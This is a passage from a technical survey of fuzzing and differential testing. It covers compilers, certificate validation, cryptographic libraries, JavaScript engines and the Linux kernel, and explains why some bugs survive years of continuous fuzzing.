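Chin and colleagues' result is encouraging given the small budget, but it is hard to say how much Atlantis added to ordinary fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz had tested some of the eight projects heavily for years and others only recently. The paper doesn't report which projects contained the ten bugs, or what an ordinary fuzzer would have found in the same 24 hours.

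## Compilers and cryptographic libraries: finding wrong answers by comparing programs

A program can finish normally, stay within its own memory and still give a wrong answer. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes and sanitizer reports would miss a compiler that turns correct source code into a faulty program, or an encryption library that gets a multiplication wrong. To catch such errors, a tester has to tell right answers from wrong ones, a difficulty that Barr, Harman and colleagues call the test oracle problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge the results, which is impractical for millions of random inputs.

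A specification that a machine could check would solve the problem, but most specifications are prose. The C standard is a long document in English, and nobody has precisely written down many of the rules that compilers follow when they optimize a program. A tester could write a program to work out the right answers, but for a compiler that would mean writing another compiler, which would have its own bugs. Usually, though, the tester can use another compiler that someone else has already written.

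### Differential testing

In differential testing, a tester gives the same input to several programs that should agree and treats any disagreement as a possible bug. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) named the method and described its use on C compilers at Digital Equipment Corporation. Suppose three compilers translate the same source code, and one resulting program prints 7 while the other two print 8. At least one compiler is probably wrong. A person needs to work out the right answer only for tests like this one, where the outputs differ.

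The inputs have to be valid enough to get past a compiler's first checks. McKeeman ranked them on seven levels, from random characters, through grammatically correct programs, to programs that compile, run without breaking C's rules and resemble real code. Even the low levels exposed bugs. One compiler crashed on a line that was too long for its buffer, and another rejected `1==1==1`, which is odd but legal. The higher levels exposed wrong answers. One compiler miscalculated `x != 0 ? x/x : 1`, which means "x divided by x, or 1 if x is zero" and so equals 1 for any whole number.

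Developers won't read a 500-line random program to find out why two compilers produce different results for it. McKeeman's system therefore deleted statements and simplified expressions as long as the results still differed, often compiling the program 10,000 times to reduce it to a few lines.

The system found new bugs every day, mostly in the compilers that Digital used for comparison rather than in its own. It was still unpopular. A typical response was "Nobody would do that," and developers with a backlog of customer complaints did not want a machine adding to it.

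### C programs with only one legal meaning

The C standard leaves the results of many operations open. If a program adds 1 to the largest value an `int` can hold, for example, the standard allows a compiler to do anything. Two compilers can then disagree without either being wrong. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) dealt with this in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* by building Csmith, a grammar-based generator of random C programs that have only one legal meaning. These programs must avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as that overflow, and must not depend on any of 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments.

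Csmith builds a program piece by piece:

1. It chooses a construct, such as a loop or an assignment, at random from a grammar for part of C.
2. It picks the variables and types the construct needs, or creates new ones.
3. It works out what the new code might read, change or point to. If the code could, say, use a pointer to a variable that no longer exists, Csmith discards it and tries again.
4. Some hazards depend on values that exist only when the program runs. Csmith guards against these by replacing risky arithmetic with calls to small functions that check for overflow first.

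The finished program prints a checksum of its global variables. If the checksum changes with the compiler or its settings, a compiler has a bug. With three or more compilers, a majority vote suggests which one is wrong.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. For example, the version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, and the function returned true. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release. Yang and colleagues estimated that each bug had cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries.

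GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source C compilers, already had large test suites. GCC's suite ran 75.13% of the compiler's lines, and adding 10,000 Csmith programs raised that to only 75.58%. Many of the bugs Csmith found were therefore probably in lines that the existing tests had run, but without the combination of features that triggered the bug. A fuzzer that kept only inputs reaching new lines would have discarded nearly all of these programs.

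CompCert, a C compiler, was a harder target because its central stages come with a computer-checked proof that they preserve a program's meaning. Csmith still found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which the proof did not cover. In one, the compiled code evaluated `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, although it is always true because `1 && x` is either 0 or 1. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor did not limit the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover more of the compiler.

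Csmith found no bugs in the optimising stages of CompCert that were covered by its proof, although every other compiler tested had bugs in those stages. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find a wrong-code error. Fuzzing therefore has much less to find where developers can write a machine-checkable specification and prove that their code meets it. Few developers have the resources to do this, and CompCert itself handles only a subset of C and optimises less than GCC does.

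### Changing code that never runs

Csmith's programs need at least two compilers, or two settings of one compiler, to compare. Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, compare two versions of the source code instead. Two programs *P* and *Q* are equivalent modulo a set of inputs *I* if

*P*(*i*) = *Q*(*i*) for every *i* in *I*.

Equivalent programs are easy to produce because they only have to behave the same way on the chosen input. Le and colleagues' tool, Orion, runs a program on an input, records which statements don't run, deletes some of them at random and compiles what is left. The new program should give the same output on that input. If it doesn't, the compiler has a bug.

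Here is a ten-line example, adapted from one of their finds in GCC:

```c
int on, stop, big, a, n;
int main(void) {
  for (n = 4; n > -30; n--)
    while (on)
      while (1) {
        n++;
        big = a > 2147483647 - n;
        if (stop) break;
      }
}
```

C sets global variables to zero at the start, so `on` is 0 and nothing inside `while (on)` ever runs. The program counts down from 4 and stops. Orion can delete `n++` without changing what the program does.

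The deletion does change how GCC optimises the program. With `n++` in place, `n` changes on every pass through the innermost loop, so the program has to recalculate `2147483647 - n` each time. Without it, the result stays the same, so GCC saves work by moving the subtraction out to the `for` loop. But the `for` loop does run, and on its sixth pass `n` is -1, so the subtraction gives 2,147,483,648, one more than an `int` can hold. GCC then detected this overflow, which its own optimisation had created, and treated it as an error in the source code. Since a valid C program never overflows in this way, GCC apparently assumed that the loop would never get that far and removed the test that ends it, so the compiled program ran forever.

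Each of these two optimisations is reasonable alone, and Le and colleagues could find the bug without knowing how either one works or anyone at GCC suspecting the pair. In another case, deleting a few lines from one of GCC's tests made a function small enough for Clang, LLVM's C compiler, to copy into the code that called it. This exposed a clash between two later optimisations. The developer who fixed the bug called it "very, very concerning".

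| Tool | Bugs in GCC | Of these, wrong code | Bugs in LLVM | Of these, wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith (reported by 2011) | 79 | 29 | 202 | 66 |
| Orion (confirmed by March 2014) | 79 | 46 | 68 | 49 |

Orion took 11 months to find these bugs, after developers had already fixed most of the ones Csmith had reported. About two-thirds were wrong-code bugs, compared with a third of Csmith's. Orion has about 1,500 lines of code, while Csmith has at least 30,000. But Orion relied on Csmith, which generated the starting programs for all but four of Orion's 195 bug reports. None of those programs had triggered a bug before Orion altered them.

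Regehr, who worked on Csmith, describes the method in *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code* as a form of metamorphic testing, in which a tester knows how two results should be related without knowing what either should be. Researchers are still developing the idea for compilers, as in *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025).

### Frankencerts

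A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority. That authority may have its own certificate from a higher one, and a browser has to check the whole chain. The rules for doing so are complicated, and a library that implements one incorrectly may accept an impostor without reporting an error.

Brubaker, Jana and colleagues (2014), in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, collected 243,246 real certificates from the internet and broke them into parts. They randomly recombined these parts, along with some artificial ones, into 8,127,600 "frankencerts". Each had the correct format, but many broke the rules about what the parts may contain. The team then ran them through encryption libraries and web browsers, and recorded whether each program accepted each certificate and, if not, the error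 code it returned.

The programs disagreed in 208 distinct ways, which the team traced by hand to 15 causes. The MatrixSSL library accepted certificates in the obsolete version 1 format as if they belonged to certificate authorities, so anyone with a valid version 1 certificate could issue a fake one for any website. GnuTLS had a subtler form of the same flaw, which none of the real certificates would have exposed. Its programmers meant to accept version 1 certificates only from authorities the user had chosen to trust, but one function cleared one setting and the next checked a different one.

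Comparing the error codes exposed another danger. When a certificate had expired and no authority had signed it, Chrome on Linux and Safari warned only about the expiry. Users often click through that warning because it usually means that an administrator forgot to renew the certificate.

The team had to understand the certificate format and choose which outputs to compare, but did not need a list of possible mistakes.

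### Arithmetic on very large numbers

Encryption often uses numbers hundreds of digits long. A library stores such a number in pieces and carries from one piece to the next, as people do when adding on paper. If a programmer mishandles a rare carry, the library can give the right answer for years before it gives a wrong one. In January 2015, OpenSSL fixed a squaring function that was wrong for only one input in 2¹²⁸. At a billion tests a second, random testing would take about 10²² years on average to find such an input.

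Ralph-Philipp Weinmann nevertheless found that bug again with AFL and a simple harness. He already knew it was there, so Zalewski's warning about hindsight applies, but the result encouraged Hanno Böck to look for unknown bugs. Böck explains on the Fuzzing Project blog that he gave two libraries the same calculation. His harness used the first two bytes of each AFL input to decide how to split the rest into numbers. If the two results differed, the harness triggered a crash, so unmodified AFL could detect a wrong answer.

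Böck compared OpenSSL with another library, libgcrypt, and found an error in how OpenSSL calculates *a*ᵇ mod *m*, the remainder when *a*ᵇ is divided by *m*. This operation is central to RSA encryption and Diffie-Hellman key exchange. He then found a similar error in Mozilla's library NSS by comparing it with OpenSSL. He and Mozilla's developers first thought the NSS error was minor, because it was in a division function that the encryption code didn't call directly. They had overlooked that the encryption code called it through another function. Böck knew of no practical attack using either bug.

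A fuzzer can also check a single library's results against each other. If the library divides *a* by *b* and returns a quotient *r* and remainder *s*, then *r* × *b* + *s* should equal *a*.

### Cryptofuzz

Guido Vranken extended these comparisons to many libraries and operations with his fuzzer Cryptofuzz. OSS-Fuzz runs it to find memory errors and crashes with sanitizers, and to find wrong output by comparing libraries or by having one library calculate the same thing in two ways. For example, a library might encrypt a message all at once and then again in chunks, and the results should match.

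Vranken (2019), in *libgcrypt integration into OSS-Fuzz differential cryptography fuzzer*, offered the service to libgcrypt's developers. Cryptofuzz could find two old bugs in hash functions instantly, and it had found new errors in libgcrypt's development version that the latest release did not contain. (A hash function reduces a message of any length to a short fingerprint.)

The current bug list in Vranken's *Cryptofuzz* has nearly 200 entries. Many are ordinary memory errors, but many others are wrong answers that caused no crash. For instance, the Go language's standard library accepted a digital signature it should have rejected. Even EverCrypt, a formally verified library, is on the list, because it crashed on processors that lacked certain instructions. Vranken has since withdrawn from open-source work, and Mozilla maintains a copy of the project.

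### Code without branches

OpenSSL's developers asked Böck to run a similar test on their code for HMAC, which uses a secret key to detect whether anyone has altered a message. AFL usually finds dozens of paths through a program within seconds, but in this test it found two.

The reason is a defence against timing attacks. Suppose a program has to choose between two values, *A* and *B*, depending on a secret bit. The obvious code says "if the bit is 1, use *A*; otherwise use *B*", and the two branches may take different times, which could reveal the bit. Branch-free code instead turns the bit into a mask, which is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0, and calculates

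(*A* AND mask) OR (*B* AND NOT mask).

This gives the same choice, but the program carries out the same instructions whatever the secret is.

It also removes the signal that guides AFL. An input one mutation away from triggering a wrong answer takes the same path as any other, so AFL discards it and does little better than blind mutation. Böck thought the two HMAC paths were probably due to input length, since a longer message has more blocks to process.

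Blind mutation is enough if the failing inputs are common. Quarkslab's *differential fuzzing for cryptography* describes a bug in libgcrypt that gave wrong results for three hash functions when the message was between 56 and 64 bytes long, or longer than that by a multiple of 64. About one length in seven is affected, so a fuzzer that varied the length and compared the results would soon find the bug. Developers normally test hash functions with a fixed list of messages and known answers, which would miss the bug if no message on the list had an affected length. Blind mutation would almost certainly miss a carry error that affects one input in 2¹²⁸, and coverage feedback would not help find it in branch-free code.

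### Wrong agreement and harmless disagreement

If every program makes the same mistake, differential testing can't detect it. Knight and Leveson ran a million random tests on each of 27 programs, written independently from a single specification, and found many errors that coincided. Yang and colleagues expected similar trouble but never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suggest this is because compilers represent programs internally in such different ways. Their result is good evidence against errors shared by two or three compilers, since the others would have disagreed, but it can't rule out an error shared by all of them.

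Cryptographic libraries are often less independent than compilers. Cryptofuzz's list includes a wrong result shared by OpenSSL, LibreSSL and BoringSSL, the last two of which began as copies of OpenSSL. Comparing only those three would probably not have exposed it. Pressure to be compatible can also lead libraries to share errors. GnuTLS once checked whether a certificate was valid for the purpose at hand. It removed the check after complaints from developers whose certificates failed it but worked with other libraries.

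The majority of programs can also be wrong. A certificate authority can certify a lower authority on the condition that the lower one adds only a final certificate to the chain. The standard allows that final certificate to belong to an authority too, but of the programs Brubaker and colleagues tested, only GnuTLS and MatrixSSL accepted such a chain. A majority vote would have marked both as wrong, even though GnuTLS was applying the rule correctly. MatrixSSL accepted the chain because it ignored such limits.

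Instead of taking a vote among several programs, testers often compare one program with a reference implementation, so errors in the reference are especially harmful. Glénaz, Goudarzi and Loayza Meneses (2025) used Quarkslab's automated test suite to improve the reference implementation of HQC, a newly standardised encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

Programs can also disagree when neither is wrong. Brubaker and colleagues say their method has no false positives, because every disagreement reflects a real difference between programs. But they found that the standard allows a few of those differences, and they had to read the source code to tell which. The compilers McKeeman tested rounded fractions differently, so he had the test programs print only a few digits. This removed the false alarms but also hid small errors in the digits that weren't printed. Csmith cannot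 compare compilers with different integer sizes, because the programs it generates can correctly print different results.

Frankencerts also missed a serious GnuTLS flaw that became public in March 2014 and was one of the flaws that prompted Neel Mehta to audit OpenSSL. Only a malformed certificate triggers the GnuTLS flaw, and every frankencert had the correct format.

### Do the compiler bugs matter?

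The developers who told McKeeman that nobody would write such code had a point. According to Shape of Code's *How useful are automatically generated compiler tests* (2020), random programs are very different from human-written ones and run parts of a compiler that human code rarely uses. This helps them find bugs, but it also suggests that few people will encounter those bugs.

Some of the compiler bugs found with random programs also affect real software. By 2011, application developers had independently reported at least eight of the wrong-code bugs that Csmith had already found. Le and colleagues used an altered random program to find a GCC bug, which they reported, and someone later discovered that the same bug made GCC miscompile the video player mplayer.

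In *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019), Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They took 45 wrong-code bugs that developers had already fixed in LLVM. Fuzzers had found 27 of them, users ten and a formal verification tool eight. For each bug, the team compiled 309 Debian Linux packages, about 10 million lines of code, with the compiler as it was just before the fix and again as it was just after. They then compared the resulting programs and ran the packages' own tests on those that differed.

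Almost half of the fuzzer-found bugs changed the compiled code of at least one package, usually in a tiny fraction of its functions. The fuzzer-found bugs caused two test failures in total, and the other 18 bugs caused one. The team examined some of the changed code by hand and found that the changes either made no difference to what the program did or would matter only in very specific circumstances.

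Three failures are too few to say which group of bugs is worse, but the study does not support the idea that fuzzers find less important bugs than users do. It is weaker evidence that wrong-code bugs are harmless in general, because the packages' tests check only part of what the packages do, and the study did not consider security, where an attacker may be able to arrange the very specific circumstances that trigger a bug. The ten bugs from users also hardly showed up in these 309 packages, even though each had affected somebody's real code.

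## Browsers and operating-system kernels: what knowledge of the input format adds

A C compiler mostly translates code its user has chosen, so it may never be given the unusual programs it would miscompile. A web browser runs JavaScript from any site its user visits, using a component called the JavaScript engine, and an attacker can write unusual programs on purpose to trigger bugs in the engine. An operating-system kernel, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, is similarly exposed because any program on the machine can send it requests.

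Browsers and operating-system kernels accept only highly structured input. AFL could produce an image file starting from the word "hello", but Zalewski didn't expect it to produce a non-trivial web page the same way. Somebody has to give the fuzzer more information about the format, and what they provide also influences which bugs it can find.

### One line of JavaScript

The line `while (bar.x)` starts a loop that repeats as long as `bar.x` counts as true. *Token-Level Fuzzing* (Salls, Jindal and colleagues, 2021) shows how a mutation-based fuzzer breaks this line by flipping bits. Typical results are `while xbar.x)`, which has lost a bracket, and `while (bar.|)`. The engine's parser, which works out the structure of the code, rejects both, so they never reach the rest of the engine.

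A JavaScript grammar has a rule that a `while` loop consists of the word `while`, an expression in brackets and a statement. A grammar-based fuzzer builds programs by applying such rules at random, so it never leaves out a bracket.

Getting past the parser is only the start. Groß, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *FUZZILLI*, explain the later stages with a program like this one:

```js
function add(a, b) { return a + b; }
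for (let i = 0; i < 10000; i++) add(i, i + 1);
```

The engine first interprets `add` slowly and records the types of values passed to it. After many calls, all with whole numbers, the just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates `add` into fast machine code that only handles whole numbers. The compiler adds a check that sends calls with other types, such as text, back to the interpreter. A fuzzer that changes `return` to `retuzn` gets a syntax error. If it changes `10000` to `1`, the program is still valid, but `add` doesn't run often enough for the engine to compile it. To test the optimiser, a fuzzer needs programs that run without errors and execute the same code many times.

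### Rare parts of PNG files

In 2007, Charles Miller (not the Miller who named fuzzing) and Zachary Peterson of Independent Security Evaluators used PNG images to measure how much a description of the input format helps a fuzzer. A PNG file consists of chunks, each with a length, a four-letter type, a checksum and usually some data. The decoder libpng, which Firefox, Opera and Safari used, recognized 21 chunk types.

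In *How Smart is Intelligent Fuzzing* (2007), Charles Miller reports that 1,631 PNG files from the internet contained an average of only five chunk types each. None had more than nine, and four types never appeared. Processing those four types takes 76% as much code as processing a minimal picture. A fuzzer that mutates ordinary pictures will hardly ever reach that code, because it would have to produce a missing type's four-byte name by chance, the same problem as with the four-byte marker.

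He then mutated three pictures, making 100,000 test files from each, and repeated the experiment with a fuzzer that corrected the checksums afterwards. The table shows how many lines of libpng ran, as a percentage of the number a minimal picture needs.

| Chunk types in the seed | Mutation only | Mutation with corrected checksums |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 85% |
| 7 | 98% | 137% |
| 9 | 139% | 150% |

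A third fuzzer, which built files from a description of all 21 types, reached 289% with only 29,511 files. That is about twice the best result from mutation and nearly five times the worst. A picture picked at random as the seed would probably have had about five types. Choosing the one with nine types more than doubled the coverage, a bigger gain than correcting the checksums.

These fuzzers were not coverage-guided, and the experiment counted lines of code rather than bugs. Miller's only comment in the slides on whether the result generalises is "Who knows?"

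### LangFuzz and the remains of old bugs

A grammar doesn't contain all the rules of a programming language. For example, it may allow a program to use a variable it never declared. The Fuzzing Book's *Fuzzing with Input Fragments* explains that fuzzers using only a grammar often fail to get past checks for the missing rules, and that including pieces of existing valid programs helps them pass.

Holler, Herzig and Zeller (2012), in *Fuzzing with Code Fragments*, built LangFuzz on this idea. It uses a grammar to split sample programs into fragments, such as expressions and statements, and recombines them into new programs. It can, for instance, replace the condition in `while (bar.x)` with an expression from another file. Some of the sample programs had triggered earlier bugs. Holler and colleagues wanted inputs that would pass the engine's checks but were unusual enough to trigger a bug.

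LangFuzz found 105 new severe vulnerabilities in Mozilla's JavaScript engine in three months. It also found 18 crashes in PHP, a language for web servers. *CodeAlchemist* (2019) puts LangFuzz's total at more than 2,300 bugs in JavaScript engines since 2011, and the Fuzzing Book later gives more than 2,600.

LangFuzz drew on old bug-triggering programs, which gave it information about where engines tend to fail. This makes it effective, but its finds are weaker evidence that fuzzing can uncover flaws no one could have imagined. Groß and colleagues object that a fuzzer that depends on existing programs will struggle to find vulnerabilities unlike those the programs already exercise. Salls and colleagues, who used the engines' own tests as seeds for a different fuzzer, noticed that some of the bugs it found closely resembled the seeds.

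### Fuzzilli and the optimiser

Fuzzilli, the tool that Groß and colleagues built to find bugs in JIT compilers, can start from a single line of JavaScript. It mutates programs in its own intermediate language, which resembles the form a compiler works on. The sum 10 + 1 looks like this:

```
v0 <- LoadInt 10
v1 <- LoadInt 1
v2 <- BinaryOperation v0, +, v1
```

Fuzzilli can replace `v1` with `v0` in the last line, change the plus to another operator, insert newly generated instructions or copy in part of another program. It then translates the result into JavaScript that always parses. It keeps a program for further mutation only if the program reached new code and finished without an uncaught error. Between 50% and 75% of the programs it generated ran correctly.

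Earlier fuzzers often wrapped each statement in an error handler so that one mistake would not stop the program. Optimisers treat such code differently. When Groß and colleagues added error handlers to programs that had triggered bugs, most no longer triggered the bugs.

Over six months, on about 500 processor cores, Fuzzilli found 17 vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engines of Chrome, Safari and Firefox, all involving JIT compilation. Three of the flaws were more than three years old, even though browser makers and outsiders had been fuzzing these engines continuously. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended Fuzzilli in *FuzzJIT*, found 33 more bugs in four engines in a month, and showed that three were exploitable.

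Many of the 17 first showed up as failed assertions, which are checks that developers write for conditions they believe always hold. The compiler in Safari's engine, for example, relied on a certain operation never triggering garbage collection, which frees unused memory. An attacker would need several carefully timed steps to exploit that mistake, and a fuzzer would be unlikely to produce them by chance, but to find the mistake the fuzzer only had to make the assertion fail.

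CVE-2018-4233, which Groß and colleagues found early in their work on Safari's engine, shows why valid structure matters:

1. A program calls a constructor, a function that sets up a new object, 100,000 times. Each time it passes an array of decimal numbers.
2. The JIT compiler produces a fast version that checks the array's type once, at the start.
3. The program has wrapped the constructor in a proxy, a JavaScript feature that runs the programmer's own code when something looks up a property. Creating the new object involves such a lookup, and it happens after the type check.
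4. On the last call, the proxy's code puts an object into the array, which changes how the engine stores the array's contents.
5. The fast version carries on as before and writes a decimal number into the array. When the program reads that entry back, the engine treats the number as a memory address, so the attacker can choose the address.

A program with a syntax error would never reach the first step, and one that stopped with an error after a few calls would never reach the second.

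### syzkaller and the kernel

Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls. On Linux, `open` opens a file and returns a number that stands for it, and `read` needs such a number. Random numbers would mostly stand for no open file, and the kernel would refuse the request. Google's kernel fuzzer, syzkaller, therefore works from written descriptions of the calls, which in simplified form look like this:

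```
resource fd[int32]
open(file ptr[in, filename], flags flags[open_flags]) fd
read(fd fd, buf buffer[out], count len[buf])
```

The first line defines `fd` as a 32-bit value that one call produces and another uses. The description of `read` also specifies that `count` is the length of the buffer. With these descriptions, syzkaller can open a file and then read from it while varying the details. Like AFL, it is guided by coverage, but its inputs are sequences of calls, and it relies on sanitizers built into the kernel.

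*SyzParam* (2025) explains that for tasks that need several steps in the right order, syzkaller has pseudo-syscalls, pieces of prepared code that the fuzzer can use as if each were a single call. *SyzHarness* (2026) says that writing one takes close knowledge of both syzkaller and the relevant part of the kernel.

Google's syzbot service has run syzkaller continuously since 2017. *Syzbot BoF (2025)*, by Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, counts more than 13,500 bugs reported to the kernel's developers. *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes* (Nogikh, 2026) gives the current rate as about 1,500 a year, so the total is probably near 15,000 now. These totals include warnings, memory leaks and deadlocks as well as vulnerabilities.

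Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian measured how much finding bugs depends on the descriptions in *SyzRetrospector*. For each of 695 bugs, they rebuilt old versions of the kernel and the fuzzer to find the earliest date on which syzbot could have found it. Syzbot could not have found about 21% of the bugs until someone wrote or updated a description. One was a memory leak in the nilfs file system that dated from August 2014. Syzbot started in 2017 but had no description of nilfs until September 2020. It found the leak 57 days later.

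Descriptions also go out of date. Of the bugs that became reachable through a change in the descriptions, 42% needed an update to an existing description. Bursey and colleagues checked 50 of their 695 results by hand and found 45 correct. The 21% probably understates the problem, because the sample could not include bugs behind calls that still have no description.

### Inputs outside the grammar

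Someone has to write a grammar or choose the seeds, and *Automated Conformance Testing for JavaScript Engines via Deep Compiler Fuzzing* (2021) points out that both take expertise and become harder as JavaScript changes. Hamelin, in *Differential paper quickie*, describes generators as complex programs that are tailored to one target and need constant adjustment.

A grammar also limits the search to what its author thought worth generating. Fuzzilli produces only programs that parse, because Groß and colleagues were not interested in parsers, which they considered simple compared with the rest of the engine. That was reasonable for finding optimiser bugs, but parsers have serious bugs too.

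Salls and colleagues found a vulnerability in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with a program whose constructor contains `super(1.1) 1;`, where the last 1 is a syntax error. V8's developers had recently added parser code that let some incorrect patterns through, and this one made V8 miscalculate a position in an array and corrupt memory in a way an attacker could exploit. Triggering CVE-2017-8729, in Microsoft's Edge, similarly requires an equals sign where an object definition should have a colon. A fuzzer that strictly follows JavaScript's grammar would never generate either program. Codenomicon's fuzzer had a similar limit until someone added support for sending heartbeats.

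A generator may leave out some valid programs. Salls and colleagues complained that Fuzzilli never assigned a new value to an existing variable, so it would miss any bug that required reassignment. The version Groß and colleagues describe has an instruction for reassignment.

### Dictionaries and coverage feedback

The easiest way to give a fuzzer some knowledge of the input format is a dictionary. Salls and colleagues gave AFL 100 of the engines' own test programs as seeds and a dictionary of every word in those programs, but V8 could parse only 10.7% of AFL's inputs. AFL still made its usual byte changes, and it could insert a dictionary word into the middle of another word.

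They therefore modified AFL to replace whole words and symbols with others, without following a grammar. It might turn `while (bar.x)` into `if (bar.x)`, which can be valid, or into `while (while.x)`, which isn't. About 30% of its inputs parsed. They ran this version and four other fuzzers on four JavaScript engines, for three days on 30 cores per engine, and repeated the test five times.

The modified AFL found 19 bugs, ordinary AFL found two, and CodeAlchemist, which assembles valid programs from fragments, found eight. The other fuzzers all missed 15 of the 19, but they found eight that the modified AFL missed. CodeAlchemist had 32,682 seeds and reached more code than the modified AFL in every engine, so coverage was a poor guide to the number of bugs. The comparison favours the modified AFL, because the other fuzzers were already public and developers had probably fixed many of the bugs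 they could find. The results are therefore better evidence that different fuzzers find different bugs than that the modified AFL finds more. The modified AFL also found a V8 bug that required a long series of valid statements, so a fuzzer without a grammar can find bugs beyond the parser.

Other hybrids combine a grammar with coverage feedback. One is Superion, a version of AFL that swaps grammatical units between programs. In 24-hour tests on Safari's engine, Groß and colleagues started Superion from a large public collection of mostly browser makers' tests. The collection covered 44.6% of the engine's branches before any fuzzing, and Superion raised this to 46.7%. Starting from random selections that covered 17%, it reached 28.1%. Fuzzilli, starting from one line, reached 43.7%. Most of Superion's coverage in the first test therefore came from tests that people had written over many years,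 as with SQLite.

### Descriptions written by language models

Language models can write some of the descriptions too, as they already write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz. KernelGPT used GPT-4 to describe Linux system calls for syzkaller. It checked each description and returned any errors to the model for repair, up to five times. According to *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), KernelGPT added 532 calls to the 3,903 that syzkaller already had. Coverage rose by only 2.3%, but the new descriptions led to 24 previously unknown bugs, 11 of which received CVEs.

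*AI Code Sandboxes* also reports results for Psyzkaller, a 2025 extension of syzkaller that learns from earlier runs which calls belong together. It covered 4.6% to 7.0% more branches than syzkaller, produced 110% to 187% more crashes and found eight previously unknown bugs. The bug count is a better measure of the improvement because many of the crashes may be duplicates.

KernelGPT saved people the work of describing 532 calls, but a model can misread the kernel's code, as a person can. The check before fuzzing can catch a description that breaks syzkaller's rules, but it may miss a valid description that omits a permitted value, which syzkaller would then be unlikely to try.

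### How much the searcher has to know

Groß and colleagues, like the people who described nilfs to syzkaller, had to know what the program would accept and have some way to recognise a failure. That is much less than knowing where the flaw is or how it works. They did not need to know that nilfs leaked memory or which of the compiler's assumptions were false.

How much information a fuzzer needs about the input format depends on how many checks the input must pass before it reaches the code being tested. For a parser, some sample programs and a list of words may be enough. To reach an optimiser reliably, the fuzzer has to produce programs that run correctly, and to reach a kernel module it may need a description of the calls that module accepts.

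Targeting a suspected component seems to matter less once the inputs are good enough. Fuzzilli has a few generators that deliberately trigger JIT compilation, and these contributed the fewest programs that reached new code. Groß and colleagues concluded that a small, constant effort to trigger compilation is enough. However, they had also set the engines to compile functions after about 100 calls, which made the optimiser much easier to reach.

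People looking for bugs can't know in advance which assumption about the input will hide one, so it makes sense to run fuzzers that make different assumptions. It also makes sense to doubt that code is free of bugs just because a fuzzer finds none. Dmitry Vyukov, one of syzkaller's developers, told kernel programmers in *syzbot dashboard* (Vyukov, 2018) that if the fuzzer was finding no bugs in their part of the kernel, it most likely wasn't testing that part.

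## Bugs that survived years of fuzzing

Vyukov's warning also applies to OpenSSL, which people had fuzzed heavily since Heartbleed. In November 2022 its developers fixed CVE-2022-3602, a memory error in the code that decodes punycode, a way of writing names such as "münchen" in plain letters ("mnchen-3ya"). An attacker could put the punycode in a certificate, and OpenSSL already had a harness for certificates that OSS-Fuzz was supposed to be running. Hanno Böck and others asked why fuzzing had missed the bug and whether anyone had learned from Heartbleed.

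### Code the harness never reached

*Why CVE-2022-3602 was not detected by fuzz testing* (2022) traces the function calls backwards from the faulty punycode decoder. OpenSSL runs this decoder when it compares an email address in a certificate with the names the issuer may certify. It does this only while verifying the certificate, that is, deciding whether to trust it. The certificate harness parsed certificates but never verified them, so it ran none of the code in OpenSSL's main verification file and would not have found the bug even if it had run for longer.

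Another harness, probably the one that imitates a TLS server, did start verification about 4,600 times, but OpenSSL stopped early because it had no valid chain of certificates to verify. Adding a self-signed certificate to the certificate harness got the fuzzer through most of the verification function, but the name check needed another well-formed certificate. Whoever writes a harness for this code therefore has to know OpenSSL well. Böck instead passed input straight to the punycode decoder. Small harnesses like his can find some bugs in seconds, but he already knew which function to test when he wrote his.

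In December 2024, a researcher at GitHub Security Lab found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing for seven years. GStreamer plays audio and video on many Linux desktops, and Ubuntu also uses it to make thumbnails when someone opens a folder of media files. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* points out that GStreamer had only two active harnesses and about 19% coverage. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage. GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* explains that ordinary media files are often megabytes long and slow a fuzzer down, so the researcher generated a set of seeds from scratch.

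GitHub partly blames a false sense of security. Some developers enrol a project in OSS-Fuzz and then forget about it, even if its build fails and OSS-Fuzz isn't testing anything.

Exiv2, a library that reads and writes image metadata, shows that fuzzing can miss bugs even after an expert has helped. Kevin Backhouse of GitHub enrolled it in OSS-Fuzz in 2021. Backhouse (2021) found this more work than he had imagined, but it exposed quite a few more bugs. More than three years later, other researchers were still reporting vulnerabilities, such as CVE-2025-26623 and CVE-2025-54080. GitHub's explanation is that people concentrate on the code that reads files, because strangers can supply the files, and neglect the code that writes them. But a website that converts its users' pictures runs both, so a stranger's file can also reach bugs in the code that writes files.

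In *Beyond the Coverage Plateau*, Gao, Pham and colleagues (2023) examined how often the harness is the obstacle when a fuzzer stops making progress. They analysed 34 blocked branches in two libraries that OSS-Fuzz tests, 12 in libpng and 22 in the graph library iGraph. They found that 21 of the blockages, including all 12 in libpng, did not depend on the fuzzer's input at all. For example, libpng converts colour to grey only if the program using it calls a certain function. The only harness never called that function, so no picture could make the conversion code run. Only three of the 34, all in iGraph, clearly depended on the input, and they required enormous graphs.

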